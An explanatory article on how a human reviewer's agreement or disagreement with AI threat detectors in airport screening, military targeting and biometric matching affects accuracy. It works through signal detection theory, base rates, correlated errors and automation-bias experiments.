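# Human oversight of AI threat detection: what a person's agreement or disagreement with the machine adds

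## What is a person asked to do when a machine reports a threat?

Threat detection is the task of deciding whether something is dangerous, such as whether a passenger's bag holds a bomb, a student on a school camera is carrying a gun, a face in a crowd belongs to a wanted person, or a radar track is an incoming missile. Software now makes the first attempt at many of these decisions, and the organisations that use it usually keep a person in the process to accept or reject its answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this human oversight as monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. Whether the person adds anything depends a good deal on how the job is set up and how rare real threats are.

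### Four outcomes and a threshold

A person decides whether something is a threat, and it either is or isn't, so there are four possible outcomes. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) sets these out for airport screening. Sending a bag that holds a prohibited item for further search is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Sending a harmless bag for further search is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection. The same terms apply to a machine's decisions.

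Two rates summarise performance. The hit rate is the share of dangerous bags the observer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags the observer flags. It matters a lot that these are shares of different groups when there are thousands of times more harmless bags than dangerous ones.

A screener judges whether something is a threat from indirect evidence, such as a dark block with wires near it, and a detector does so from a computed score. Signal detection theory, which grew out of the study of the senses, treats this evidence as an amount on a single scale. Threats tend to produce more evidence than harmless things do, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap, so some harmless laptops look more threatening than some bombs. *Beyond detection rate* describes the observer as setting a criterion, or threshold, on the scale and answering "threat" whenever the evidence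 exceeds it.

People often confuse sensitivity with the threshold. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell threats from harmless things, measured by how far apart the ranges for the two lie. The threshold is the point at which the observer starts calling something a threat. Better training or a better scanner can increase sensitivity. An order to be stricter only moves the threshold, so hits and false alarms rise or fall together. At the extreme, a screener who flags every bag has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

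Sterchi and colleagues compared two instructions, using 31 professional screeners and 128 simulated bag images. For half of the images, the screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint. For the other half, they were told to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The analysis excludes ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the remaining 21, the stricter instruction raised the hit rate from 79% to 90% for items they knew from training and from 58% to 71% for items they had never seen. The false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Eye tracking gave no sign that the screeners looked at the hidden items more often under the stricter instruction, and they caught more weapons mostly because they were more willing to call an object a weapon.

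The gap between 79% and 58% detection, at the same 9% false-alarm rate, is a difference in sensitivity, because the unfamiliar items were harder to tell from ordinary clutter. The rise from 79% to 90% is a change of threshold, which also increased the screeners' false alarms.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (d-prime):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means guessing. d′ is supposed to stay the same when only the threshold changes, but in this experiment it fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar items under the stricter instruction. This is probably because d′ assumes equal spread in the two ranges, whereas prohibited items differ a great deal in how hard they are to spot. A version of the measure that allows for unequal spread barely changed (2.03 and 2.08). A sensitivity figure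 calculated from a single hit rate and a single false-alarm rate is therefore an approximation, and small differences between two such figures may come from the threshold alone.

### Who goes first, and who decides

When a person and a machine both judge possible threats, someone has to decide which judges first and what happens when they disagree. Most cases fit one of four arrangements.

In **alarm review**, a machine flags possible threats and a person decides whether to accept what it flags. Airports that use explosives detection for cabin baggage often work this way. The software highlights a suspicious area in the X-ray image, and the screener decides on screen whether the bag can go or needs a search. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a common alternative in which every bag that sets off the detector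 goes straight to secondary search, where staff open it by hand or test it for traces of explosive. Under that procedure, nobody can dismiss the alarm by looking at the image.

In a **second opinion**, the person makes a judgment before seeing the machine's answer, and also makes the final decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used this order in an experiment on military target identification. Respondents identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Unlike alarm review, this order leaves a record of what the person thought before the machine's answer could influence them.

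With a **veto**, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. The standard example is Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) compares its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it, which is a form of alarm review. In automatic mode, the operator has a veto, and the system fires unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator has the final decision only until the time to intervene runs out.

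*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces a well-known scale of automation by Sheridan and Verplank, on which acting only "if the human approves" and allowing the human "a restricted time to veto" are adjacent levels. The two modes lead to opposite errors when an operator is distracted, unsure or still reading the screen. A system that needs approval does nothing, so a real missile may get through, whereas a system that allows a veto fires and may hit a friendly aircraft. The US military makes a related distinction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A weapon with a "human in the loop" engages only targets that an operator has selected, while one with a "human on the loop" has operators who can monitor and halt it.

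In **double judgement**, two observers judge separately and a rule settles any disagreement. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires this when a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example from a face in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. (The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.) The final decision depends on the rule rather than on any one person. Because the rule requires two confirmations, either reviewer can block the action alone. A rule that let either reviewer trigger the action would work like a lower threshold, with more hits and more false alarms.

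Real systems mix these. A bag can go through on-screen alarm review and then a hand search, and the EU's two reviewers are themselves reviewing a machine's match. The person who formally has the final decision may also not make it in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) points out that operators may decline to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. It also argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

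### Agreement, override and the truth

A person who reviews a machine's threat reports has, in a sense, two detection tasks: detecting the threat and detecting the machine's mistakes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, take this view and apply signal detection theory to people looking for wrong outputs. Reviewers can differ in how well they tell the machine's errors from its correct answers and, separately, in how readily they step in.

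The person either agrees with the machine or overrides it by deciding against its answer. Either choice can be right or wrong, which gives four cases, and the consequences of each depend on whether the machine raised an alarm.

| Machine | Truth | If the person agrees | If the person overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Threat | Right agreement: a hit | Wrong override: a miss |
| Alarm | Harmless | Wrong agreement: a false alarm | Right override: a correct rejection |
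| Silence | Threat | Wrong agreement: a miss | Right override: a hit |
| Silence | Harmless | Right agreement: a correct rejection | Wrong override: a false alarm |

The word "override" means very little until we know whether the machine raised an alarm. Overriding an alarm can prevent a needless search or let a bomb through, while flagging a bag that the machine cleared can catch a bomb or delay a family over a harmless hair dryer.

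Some arrangements also rule out the bottom half of the table, because the reviewer sees only the machine's alarms. Such a reviewer can remove false alarms, and can turn hits into misses by dismissing real threats, but cannot catch a threat that the machine failed to flag. So this kind of review can never raise the combined hit rate above the machine's own. All four rows apply to an airport screener who looks at every image, whether or not the machine raised an alarm.

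It is also hard to find out which case occurred. When a screener clears an alarm, nobody opens the bag, so a right override and a wrong one look the same at the time. Airports partly get around this by planting cases with known answers. They project stored images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags and send testers through with simulated devices. Even then, a reviewer who answers only "threat" can seem more accurate than they were, because the alarm may have been a miscue that marked the wrong object in a bag that also contained a real threat.

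Researchers use two simpler measures to describe how people respond to the machine, regardless of whether they are right. Huegli and colleagues define compliance as how often a person answers "threat" when the machine raises an alarm, and reliance as how often a person answers "no threat" when it is silent. Both high compliance with a poor machine and low compliance with a good one are bad signs.

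### A million bags

How often should a reviewer expect an alarm to be real? The detector that Huegli and colleagues simulated finds 75% of bombs and wrongly flags 9% of harmless bags. If it screens a million bags and 100 of them contain a bomb, the base rate, or the share of all cases that are real threats, is one in 10,000. The figure of 100 is assumed for easy arithmetic and is probably far too high for an actual airport.

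| | Bags with a bomb | Harmless bags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 75 | 89,991 | 90,066 |
| Silence | 25 | 909,909 | 909,934 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

There are 75 true alarms and about 90,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,200 is real. That share is the positive predictive value. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, it is:

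$$\text{PPV} = \frac{H \times b}{H \times b + F \times (1-b)}$$

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates, so a better detector helps less than one might hope. Huegli and colleagues give ranges of 75–90% for hits and 6–20% for false alarms in modern equipment of this class. A machine with the best figure from each range would still be wrong in about 667 of 668 alarms. If the million bags held ten bombs instead of a hundred, the original detector would be right about once in 12,000 alarms.

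An alarm still raises the chance of a bomb about eightfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,200, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 36,000. Even so, a bag that sets off the alarm is almost certainly harmless, and the reviewer needs something other than the alarm to find the exceptions.

A reviewer who clears every alarm without looking is right 99.9% of the time but lets all 75 flagged bombs through. If the reviewer instead accepts every alarm, all 75 are caught, but 90,000 harmless bags are also sent to be searched, and the airport could have skipped the on-screen review and saved the salary. The review is useful only if the person can see something in the image that separates the bombs from the harmless bags, and can keep doing so. In the study by Sterchi and colleagues, screeners working normally took about seven seconds on average to clear a harmless bag correctly. At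 that pace, a reviewer would spend over two hours continuously examining alarms for each real bomb. Long runs of false alarms can also lead people to disregard true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

Asking the reviewer to be stricter has a drawback too, because it raises false alarms along with hits. Sterchi and colleagues' instructions moved screeners from 79% hits and 9% false alarms to 90% and 25%. If the same shift occurred among screeners checking the million bags, they would catch 11 more bombs and stop about 160,000 more harmless bags. That may be worth it given the harm a bomb can do, but the screeners would be accepting more false alarms to miss fewer bombs, not getting better at telling the two kinds of bag apart. It is doubtful that the shift would carry over, because half of the images in that test contained a prohibited item. Sterchi and colleagues cite earlier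 baggage experiments in which people who saw fewer targets flagged fewer bags, and so had fewer false alarms and fewer hits.

Experiments on automated alarms also call for caution. Targets are much more common in these experiments than at a checkpoint, so participants learn to trust or distrust alarms that are much more likely to be right. Huegli and colleagues put explosives in 4.2% of their test images, so about one alarm in four was real. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* used a product-inspection task in which half of the products were faulty, and 90% of the alarms from the better of its two alarm systems were correct. With the same sensitivity and threshold, but only one faulty product in 10,000, that system would be right about once in 1,100 alarms.

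Automation bias is following a machine more than its accuracy or the visible evidence warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes under it both acting on a system's wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave that name to people's preference for human forecasters over more accurate algorithms. Here, it means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. Both terms describe a tendency to trust a machine more or less than the evidence warrants, so a single mistake rarely establishes either. If a screener correctly clears 1,199 false alarms and then clears the real one, we can't tell from that record alone whether the cause was aversion, the cry-wolf effect or a bomb that looked very much like a laptop.

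## When person and machine disagree, which is more likely to be right?

When a machine flags a bag that the screener thinks is harmless, which of them is more likely to be right depends on how accurate each one is and how rare threats are. Rarity often matters more. If the person and the machine make mistakes independently, a short calculation using their accuracy and the rarity of threats gives the probability that each is right.

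### Weighing two answers

The likelihood ratio of an answer is how many times more often an observer gives that answer for a real threat than for something harmless. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the two ratios are:

$$LR(\text{threat}) = \frac{H}{F} \qquad\qquad LR(\text{no threat}) = \frac{1-H}{1-F}$$

*RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era*, a review of virus testing, gives the same definitions for medical tests. A ratio above 1 makes a threat more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. The ratios apply to odds rather than probabilities, so a base rate of 1% is entered as odds of 1 to 99. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, combines several results by multiplying the starting odds by each ratio in turn. This works for two observers only if their errors are independent. The person must be no more or less likely to miss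 a real threat when the machine has missed it, and the same must hold for false alarms on harmless things.

If a machine catches 90% of threats and falsely flags 10% of harmless cases, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. For a person with rates of 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4 when they answer "threat" and 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, when they answer "no threat". If the machine flags something and the person thinks it is harmless, the combined ratio is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. At a base rate of 50%, the odds of a threat are then 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance. At a base rate of 1%, they are 2.25 to 99, or about 2%.

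| Machine | Person | Combined ratio | Chance of a threat at a 50% base rate | Chance at a 1% base rate | Threats per 10,000 cases at 1% | Harmless per 10,000 cases at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Threat | 36 | 97% | 27% | 72 | 198 |
| Threat | No threat | 2.25 | 69% | 2.2% | 18 | 792 |
| No threat | Threat | 0.44 | 31% | 0.4% | 8 | 1,782 |
| No threat | No threat | 0.03 | 3% | 0.03% | 2 | 7,128 |

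When half of all cases are real threats, the machine is probably right in any disagreement because it is more accurate than the person. When only 1% are real threats, whichever of the two answers "no threat" is almost certainly right. If the machine reports a threat and the person doesn't, the machine is more likely to be right only when more than 31% of cases are real threats.

In this example, the machine is right in 69% of disagreements at any base rate, but that average hides how much depends on whether the person or the machine raised the alarm. At a 1% base rate, most disagreements are cases in which the person flags something harmless that the machine passed, but when the machine raises the alarm and the person overrides it, the person is right 98% of the time. That record would look excellent in an audit of overrides, yet the same overrides let through 18 of the 90 threats the machine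 had caught.

A change in the base rate doesn't affect the ratios if the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. That assumption is safer for a machine with a fixed threshold than for a person, who may move the threshold when threats become rarer or when the rewards for hits and false alarms change. When Sterchi and colleagues gave screeners a stricter instruction, the ratio for familiar items fell from about 8.8 to 3.6 for a "threat" answer and from 0.23 to 0.13 for a "no threat" answer. An alarm from a strict screener is therefore weaker evidence of a threat, but a strict screener's decision to clear a bag that the machine flagged is stronger evidence against one.

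Breast screening offers a check on the general pattern, although both observers there are people. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway whose mammograms two radiologists read independently. From the paper's counts, screening found cancer in about 16% of the cases that both radiologists marked as suspicious, and about 2% of those that only one marked. These are close to the 27% and 2% in the example, at a base rate of roughly 0.6%. The study's 2% is probably a little low, because the radiologists discussed every disagreement and dismissed about three-quarters of them without further tests, and some of those women did have cancer.

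### Both, either or a third judge

An organisation can settle disagreements by a fixed rule. If it acts only when the person and the machine both flag an item as a threat, the hit rate in the example is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If it acts when either flags an item, the hit rate rises to 98%, because the organisation misses only the threats that both miss. The false-alarm rate also rises, to 28%, because a mistake by either one is enough to flag a harmless item.

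*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives these formulas for pairs of medical tests and shows that the order of the tests changes the amount of work but not the combined rates. Under the "both" rule, if the machine goes first, the person only needs to examine the items it flagged, which in the example are about 11% of cases at a 1% base rate. This is alarm review, and the small workload explains much of its appeal to an employer. Under the "either" rule, the person has to examine everything the machine did not flag, which is the other 89%.

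There are sixteen ways to turn two yes-or-no answers into one decision. Böttcher and colleagues note that if each test does better than chance, the only efficient rules are to raise an alarm when both tests are positive, to raise one when either is positive, or to rely on one test alone. Any other rule produces fewer hits or more false alarms without gaining anything in return.

The costs of the two errors decide between these three. Acting makes sense when the odds of a threat, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. At a 1% base rate, the odds are 1 to 44 when only the machine raises an alarm, and about 1 to 223 when only the person does. So an organisation that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should require both to agree. If it considers a miss 100 times as bad, it should follow the machine and ignore the person, and at 300 times it should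 act on either alarm. (If a miss is less than about three times as bad, even two alarms are not enough.)

If one case in 10,000 is a threat, the two dividing lines move to about 4,400 and 22,500. Acting on either alarm may still be better at an airport, where a false alarm means a few minutes of searching and a miss may mean the loss of an aircraft. The case for requiring the person and machine to agree is much stronger when acting means firing a missile, because a false alarm can then kill people just as a miss can.

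*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows the effect of an "either" rule, which recalls a woman if either of two radiologists would. Among 99,013 mammograms, adding the second radiologist's recalls to the first's found 82 more cancers and recalled 530 more healthy women, or about six and a half needless recalls for each extra cancer. Leaving aside the radiologist's time, the second reader is worth having if a missed cancer is worse than seven needless recalls.

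The third option is to send only the disagreements to another judge. In the example, person and machine disagree on 26% of cases. Suppose the third judge also has 80% hits and 20% false alarms and makes errors independently of the other two. The combined hit rate is then 72% + 0.26 × 80%, or about 93%, and the false-alarm rate is about 7%. Both figures are better than the machine's 90% and 10%, whereas the "both" rule and the "either" rule each improve only one of them.

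This amounts to a majority vote among three. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* supports using a simple majority in somewhat larger groups. In its experiments, groups of five or seven people voted on whether a noisy display contained a signal. They did best when a simple majority decided and worse when the rule required a larger majority.

Always siding with the machine would settle 69% of the disagreements correctly, so a third judge is useful only if they beat that rate on the disputed cases. A judge who is right 80% of the time overall may well fall short, because disputed cases tend to be hard. In Norway, the invasive tumours that only one radiologist had marked had a median diameter of 11 mm, against 14 mm for those that both had marked. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, found the same tendency in an English screening service that used a third reader. Of 5,635 disputed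 readings, the service recalled 27%, and 8.4% of the recalled women had cancer. The cancers found again came to about 2% of all disputed readings. We can't tell from these figures how many cancers the third reader dismissed.

### When the errors are shared

These figures assume that the person and the machine make errors independently, but a person who can see the machine's answer may copy it. Suppose the person in the example does so in a random half of cases and judges the rest as before. The machine raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless items. The person copies half of these false alarms, which gives 5%, and independently makes the same mistake on a fifth of the other half, which gives another 1%. The "both" rule now produces false alarms on 6% of harmless items instead of 2%.

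| | Independent judgements | Person copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Both" rule: hits | 72% | 81% |
| "Both" rule: false alarms | 2% | 6% |
| "Either" rule: hits | 98% | 94% |
| "Either" rule: false alarms | 28% | 19% |
| Cases in dispute | 26% | 13% |
| Chance of a threat when both flag it (1% base rate) | 27% | 12% |
| Chance of a threat when only the machine flags it (1% base rate) | 2% | 2% |

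Copying the machine moves the results of both rules closer to the machine's own 90% and 10%. It halves the number of disagreements, but each one is as informative as before, because a person who disagrees with the machine cannot have been copying it. Only agreement becomes less informative, and the chance of a threat when person and machine both raise an alarm falls from 27% to 12%.

Copying a more accurate machine half the time improves the person's own record, from 80% hits and 20% false alarms to 85% and 15%. A manager who measured only this would think the second check had improved. The manager would multiply the machine's 10% false-alarm rate by the person's 15% and expect the "both" rule to flag 1.5% of harmless items, but the true figure is 6%.

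The general formula adds a correction for correlated errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it for pairs of AI models, and Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use it for a person and a machine. If the two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, then:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

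For the harmless items in the copying example, the first term is 1.5% and the second is 4.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42. Even if the correlation is unknown, the individual rates set some limits on the combined rates. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* shows that the "either" rule's false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two false-alarm rates, and the "both" rule's hit rate is at least the sum of the two hit rates minus 100%. For the original pair, that means at most 30% false alarms and at least 70% hits. In the worst case for shared errors, the person raises every false alarm the machine does, and the "both" rule removes none of them.

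A person and a machine can make the same error even when neither knows the other's answer. Often they are looking at the same image. A knife lying edge-on to the X-ray beam appears as a thin line to both the software and the screener. They may also rely on the same faulty record. If a police watchlist has the wrong photograph under a wanted person's name, the software and the officer can both match a face to the photograph correctly and still misidentify the person. Asking the officer to judge before seeing the software's answer prevents copying, but both would still be using the wrong photograph.

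*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), a paper on AI models built to assist people, assumes that human and model errors are independent on easy cases, where human mistakes are mostly occasional slips. This seems reasonable, but the paper acknowledges that the assumption fails when person and model share a systematic weakness, such as being misled by the same visual artefact. However, the cases for which an organisation most wants a second check are usually harder.

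*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how, when two tests tend to agree, the second catches more of the cases that the first caught and fewer of those that the first missed. In the copying example, the person flags 90% of the threats that the machine flagged but only 40% of those that it missed, down from 80%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much errors overlap between pairs drawn from 15 language models that judged the same true-or-false statements. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. On average, disagreement exposed about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate member of a pair, and the other member shared the rest. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false statements that both members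 accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. This is because correlation affects only the second term of the formula, so a reviewer whose errors are less correlated with the machine's but more frequent may leave just as many errors unnoticed. A person and a machine might share more or fewer errors than these pairs of models did.

### Combining degrees of confidence

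A yes-or-no answer throws away how sure each observer was. If both give a graded rating instead, signal detection theory puts a ceiling on what any combination of them can achieve. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, a report on experiments for the US Air Force, gives the formula for *m* observers:

$$d'_{\text{ideal}} = \sqrt{\frac{m\,\sigma^2}{1-\rho} + \frac{m\,\mu^2}{1+\rho(m-1)}}$$

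Here *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the observers' individual d′ values. The correlation *ρ* is now between the observers' ratings, within threats and within harmless items, rather than between the errors in their final answers.

The machine in the example has a d′ of 2.56 and the person has 1.68. If their ratings are independent, an ideal combination reaches 3.07, enough for about 94% hits with 6% false alarms. The "both" and "either" rules each score only 2.64, because they ignore confidence. If the ratings have a correlation of 0.5, however, the ideal combination falls to 2.60. Even a perfect method of weighing the two would then add almost nothing to the machine alone, and at a correlation of 0.66 it would add nothing at all. (Above that, the formula gives a gain again, but only by giving the person's suspicion a *negative* weight, to cancel out noise that the two share. It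 is hard to imagine a checkpoint run that way.)

People seem to be fairly good at combining independent judgements. In some conditions, Sorkin's teams came close to the theoretical limit. People were worse at combining correlated judgements. In one experiment, observers rated a noisy display, saw ratings from simulated colleagues and then made a final decision. They gave slightly too much weight to groups whose members were individually more accurate and agreed more with one another, even when those groups supplied no more information overall than the other group.

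Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyse how this kind of mistake affects a person with an AI adviser. They treat evidence as a set of separate cues, some of which the person and the AI share. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared cues twice. In the example, if the person's suspicion came entirely from cues the machine had already used, the two alarms together would have a likelihood ratio of 9 rather than 36, and the chance of a threat at a 1% base rate would be 8% rather than 27%.

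Kong and colleagues prove that a person who correctly accounts for the cues they share with the AI never does worse with it than without it. If the person ignores this overlap and trusts the AI fully, a more capable AI can make the final decisions *less* accurate once the person already has more than half of its cues. Trusting the AI somewhat less can partly make up for counting the shared cues twice, so a reviewer who seems stubborn may be closer to the right answer than one who fully trusts every alarm. These results are theoretical and don't show how real pairs perform.

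### What the disagreement rate leaves out

For yes-or-no judgements, a simple identity connects disagreement with error. Take any set of cases. Let *a* be the share in which only the machine is wrong, *b* the share in which only the person is wrong, and *c* the share in which both are. The machine's error rate is *a* + *c* and the person's is *b* + *c*. Because there are only two possible answers, the two disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is *a* + *b*. Adding the error rates gives:

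$$\underbrace{(a+c)}_{\text{machine's errors}} + \underbrace{(b+c)}_{\text{person's errors}} = \underbrace{(a+b)}_{\text{disagreement}} + \;2\underbrace{c}_{\text{both wrong}}$$

Guo and colleagues use a rearranged version for human-AI teams. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) give the same result divided by two in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, crediting earlier work by Lacasse and colleagues. In that form, the average of the two error rates equals the rate at which both are wrong plus half the rate at which they disagree. An organisation that settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would have the same error rate. In the example this is 15%, which is worse than using the machine alone.

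Suppose the machine is wrong in 10% of cases and the person in 20%. If they judge independently, they disagree in 26% of cases and are both wrong in 2% (10% + 20% = 26% + 2 × 2%). If the person copies the machine half the time, the person's error rate falls to 15% and disagreement halves to 13%, but both are wrong in 6% of cases (10% + 15% = 13% + 2 × 6%). An organisation that took falling disagreement as a sign of improvement would be wrong, at least about the errors that nobody is going to catch, which have tripled.

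The disagreement rate is easy to measure because, as *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) points out, it doesn't depend on the true answers. If a person and a machine disagree on 26% of cases, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate must be at least 13%. But a low disagreement rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because a pair that never disagrees may make no mistakes or may make all the same ones.

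The identity holds only when there are two possible answers. Two operators who can label an aircraft friendly, hostile or unknown may disagree and both be wrong. A miscue can also look like agreement if the machine and the screener both answer "threat" but mean different objects in the bag.

It also helps to apply the identity to threats and harmless items separately, because threats that both observers miss are far too rare to show in any overall figure. In the example, with a 1% base rate, they make up only two cases in 10,000. In Norway, such cases were found only because the cancers later appeared. Martiniussen and colleagues counted 911 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, and both radiologists had passed 735 of them. Not all of those were mistakes, since some tumours had probably grown in the meantime. In earlier reviews, radiologists who knew the diagnosis could see 20–25% of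 such cancers on the previous images. A checkpoint gets no such later diagnosis, so it has to plant threats or recheck a sample of the agreed cases.

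## What do people do when a machine contradicts their first judgement?

When a machine's second opinion contradicts a person's first answer, the person can keep that answer or switch. If there are only two possible answers, switching either corrects a mistake or creates one.

| First answer | Machine's answer | If the person keeps the first answer | If the person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right override | A right answer lost |
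| Wrong | Right | A correction refused | A mistake corrected |
| Right | Right | Right agreement | Rare |
| Wrong | Wrong | A shared mistake | Rare |

Many experiments report the switching rate, the share of cases in which people change their answer. As Kong and colleagues point out, this measures how often advice changes decisions, not how often it improves them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses two more informative measures: how often people accept the machine's correction when they were wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right. A person who never switches scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also counts acceptance only where the person's first answer differed from the machine's. Including cases where the two already agreed would make people look stubborn when they had no reason to switch.

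### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, recalled which symbol it had carried, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then either fired a missile or withdrew.

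The robot agreed with the participant at random, in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right. It had introduced itself as fallible, and participants got no feedback on whether any answer was correct. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

The first experiment used 135 students in a laboratory, with a robot either physically present or projected on a screen. The second used 423 American adults online.

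| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Change in confidence when the robot agreed and they kept their answer | +16 points | +16 points |
| Change in confidence when the robot disagreed and they kept their answer | −9 points | −8 points |

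UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), rounds these results to two-thirds of people changing their minds and accuracy falling from about 70% to about 50%. The 50% figure applies only to trials where the robot disagreed. People almost never changed an answer that the robot supported, so accuracy across all trials probably fell to about 63% for the students and 53% for the online adults.

The students showed some judgement about when to defer to the machine. If their first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as elsewhere, the published rates imply that they switched about 53% of the time when they had been right and 72% when they had been wrong. The online results are less consistent. The same calculation implies that online participants switched more often when they had been right, but the paper's regression found the opposite, so the 41.3% is best treated as approximate.

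Twelve trials gave participants little evidence that the robot was guessing, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might reasonably have inferred it from how often the robot disagreed. If a robot were right 90% of the time and its partner 72%, and their errors were independent, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that they disagreed in at least six of 12 trials. The online adults rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Since they believed the robot was more able, switching was reasonable. That belief was wrong, but nothing in the task would have corrected it quickly.

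The robot's agreement raised students' confidence by 16 points. This effect is harder to defend, because the robot agreed at random and its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right. In a real system, it would make a shared mistake harder to catch, since the person would be surer of the answer and less inclined to look again. By contrast, students who gave way to the robot were no more confident afterwards (48 out of 100) than before (49), so they seem to have deferred without being persuaded.

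When the robot contradicted them, people were also more likely to withdraw an alarm, changing "enemy" to "civilian", than to raise one, probably because they were reluctant to kill. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people switched after 65% of contradictions when the adviser was a box-like machine that gave its opinion as text, and after 68% when it was humanlike.

### Friend or foe in nine countries

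Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

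After each first answer, respondents usually saw advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A note said the adviser had either had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the note said. In one of the nine conditions, respondents got no advice and could not change their answers.

Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Skill mattered somewhat. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

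The paper's main finding is that people with some background in AI were more likely to switch their judgement on an AI's advice than people with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn scored this background from 0 to 1, using a short quiz, how much respondents had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching was 20% at the lowest score, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest. They explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding. They suggest that novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

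The curve probably doesn't show all of this, because it measures switching rather than error. Half of the advice was right, so a fall in switching from 25% to 16% could mean that people abandoned fewer right answers or that they refused more corrections. The paper has some evidence that experience helps. Among respondents who did badly during practice, the share of switches that went from wrong to right, rather than from right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But that comparison leaves out everyone who kept a wrong answer after getting good advice.

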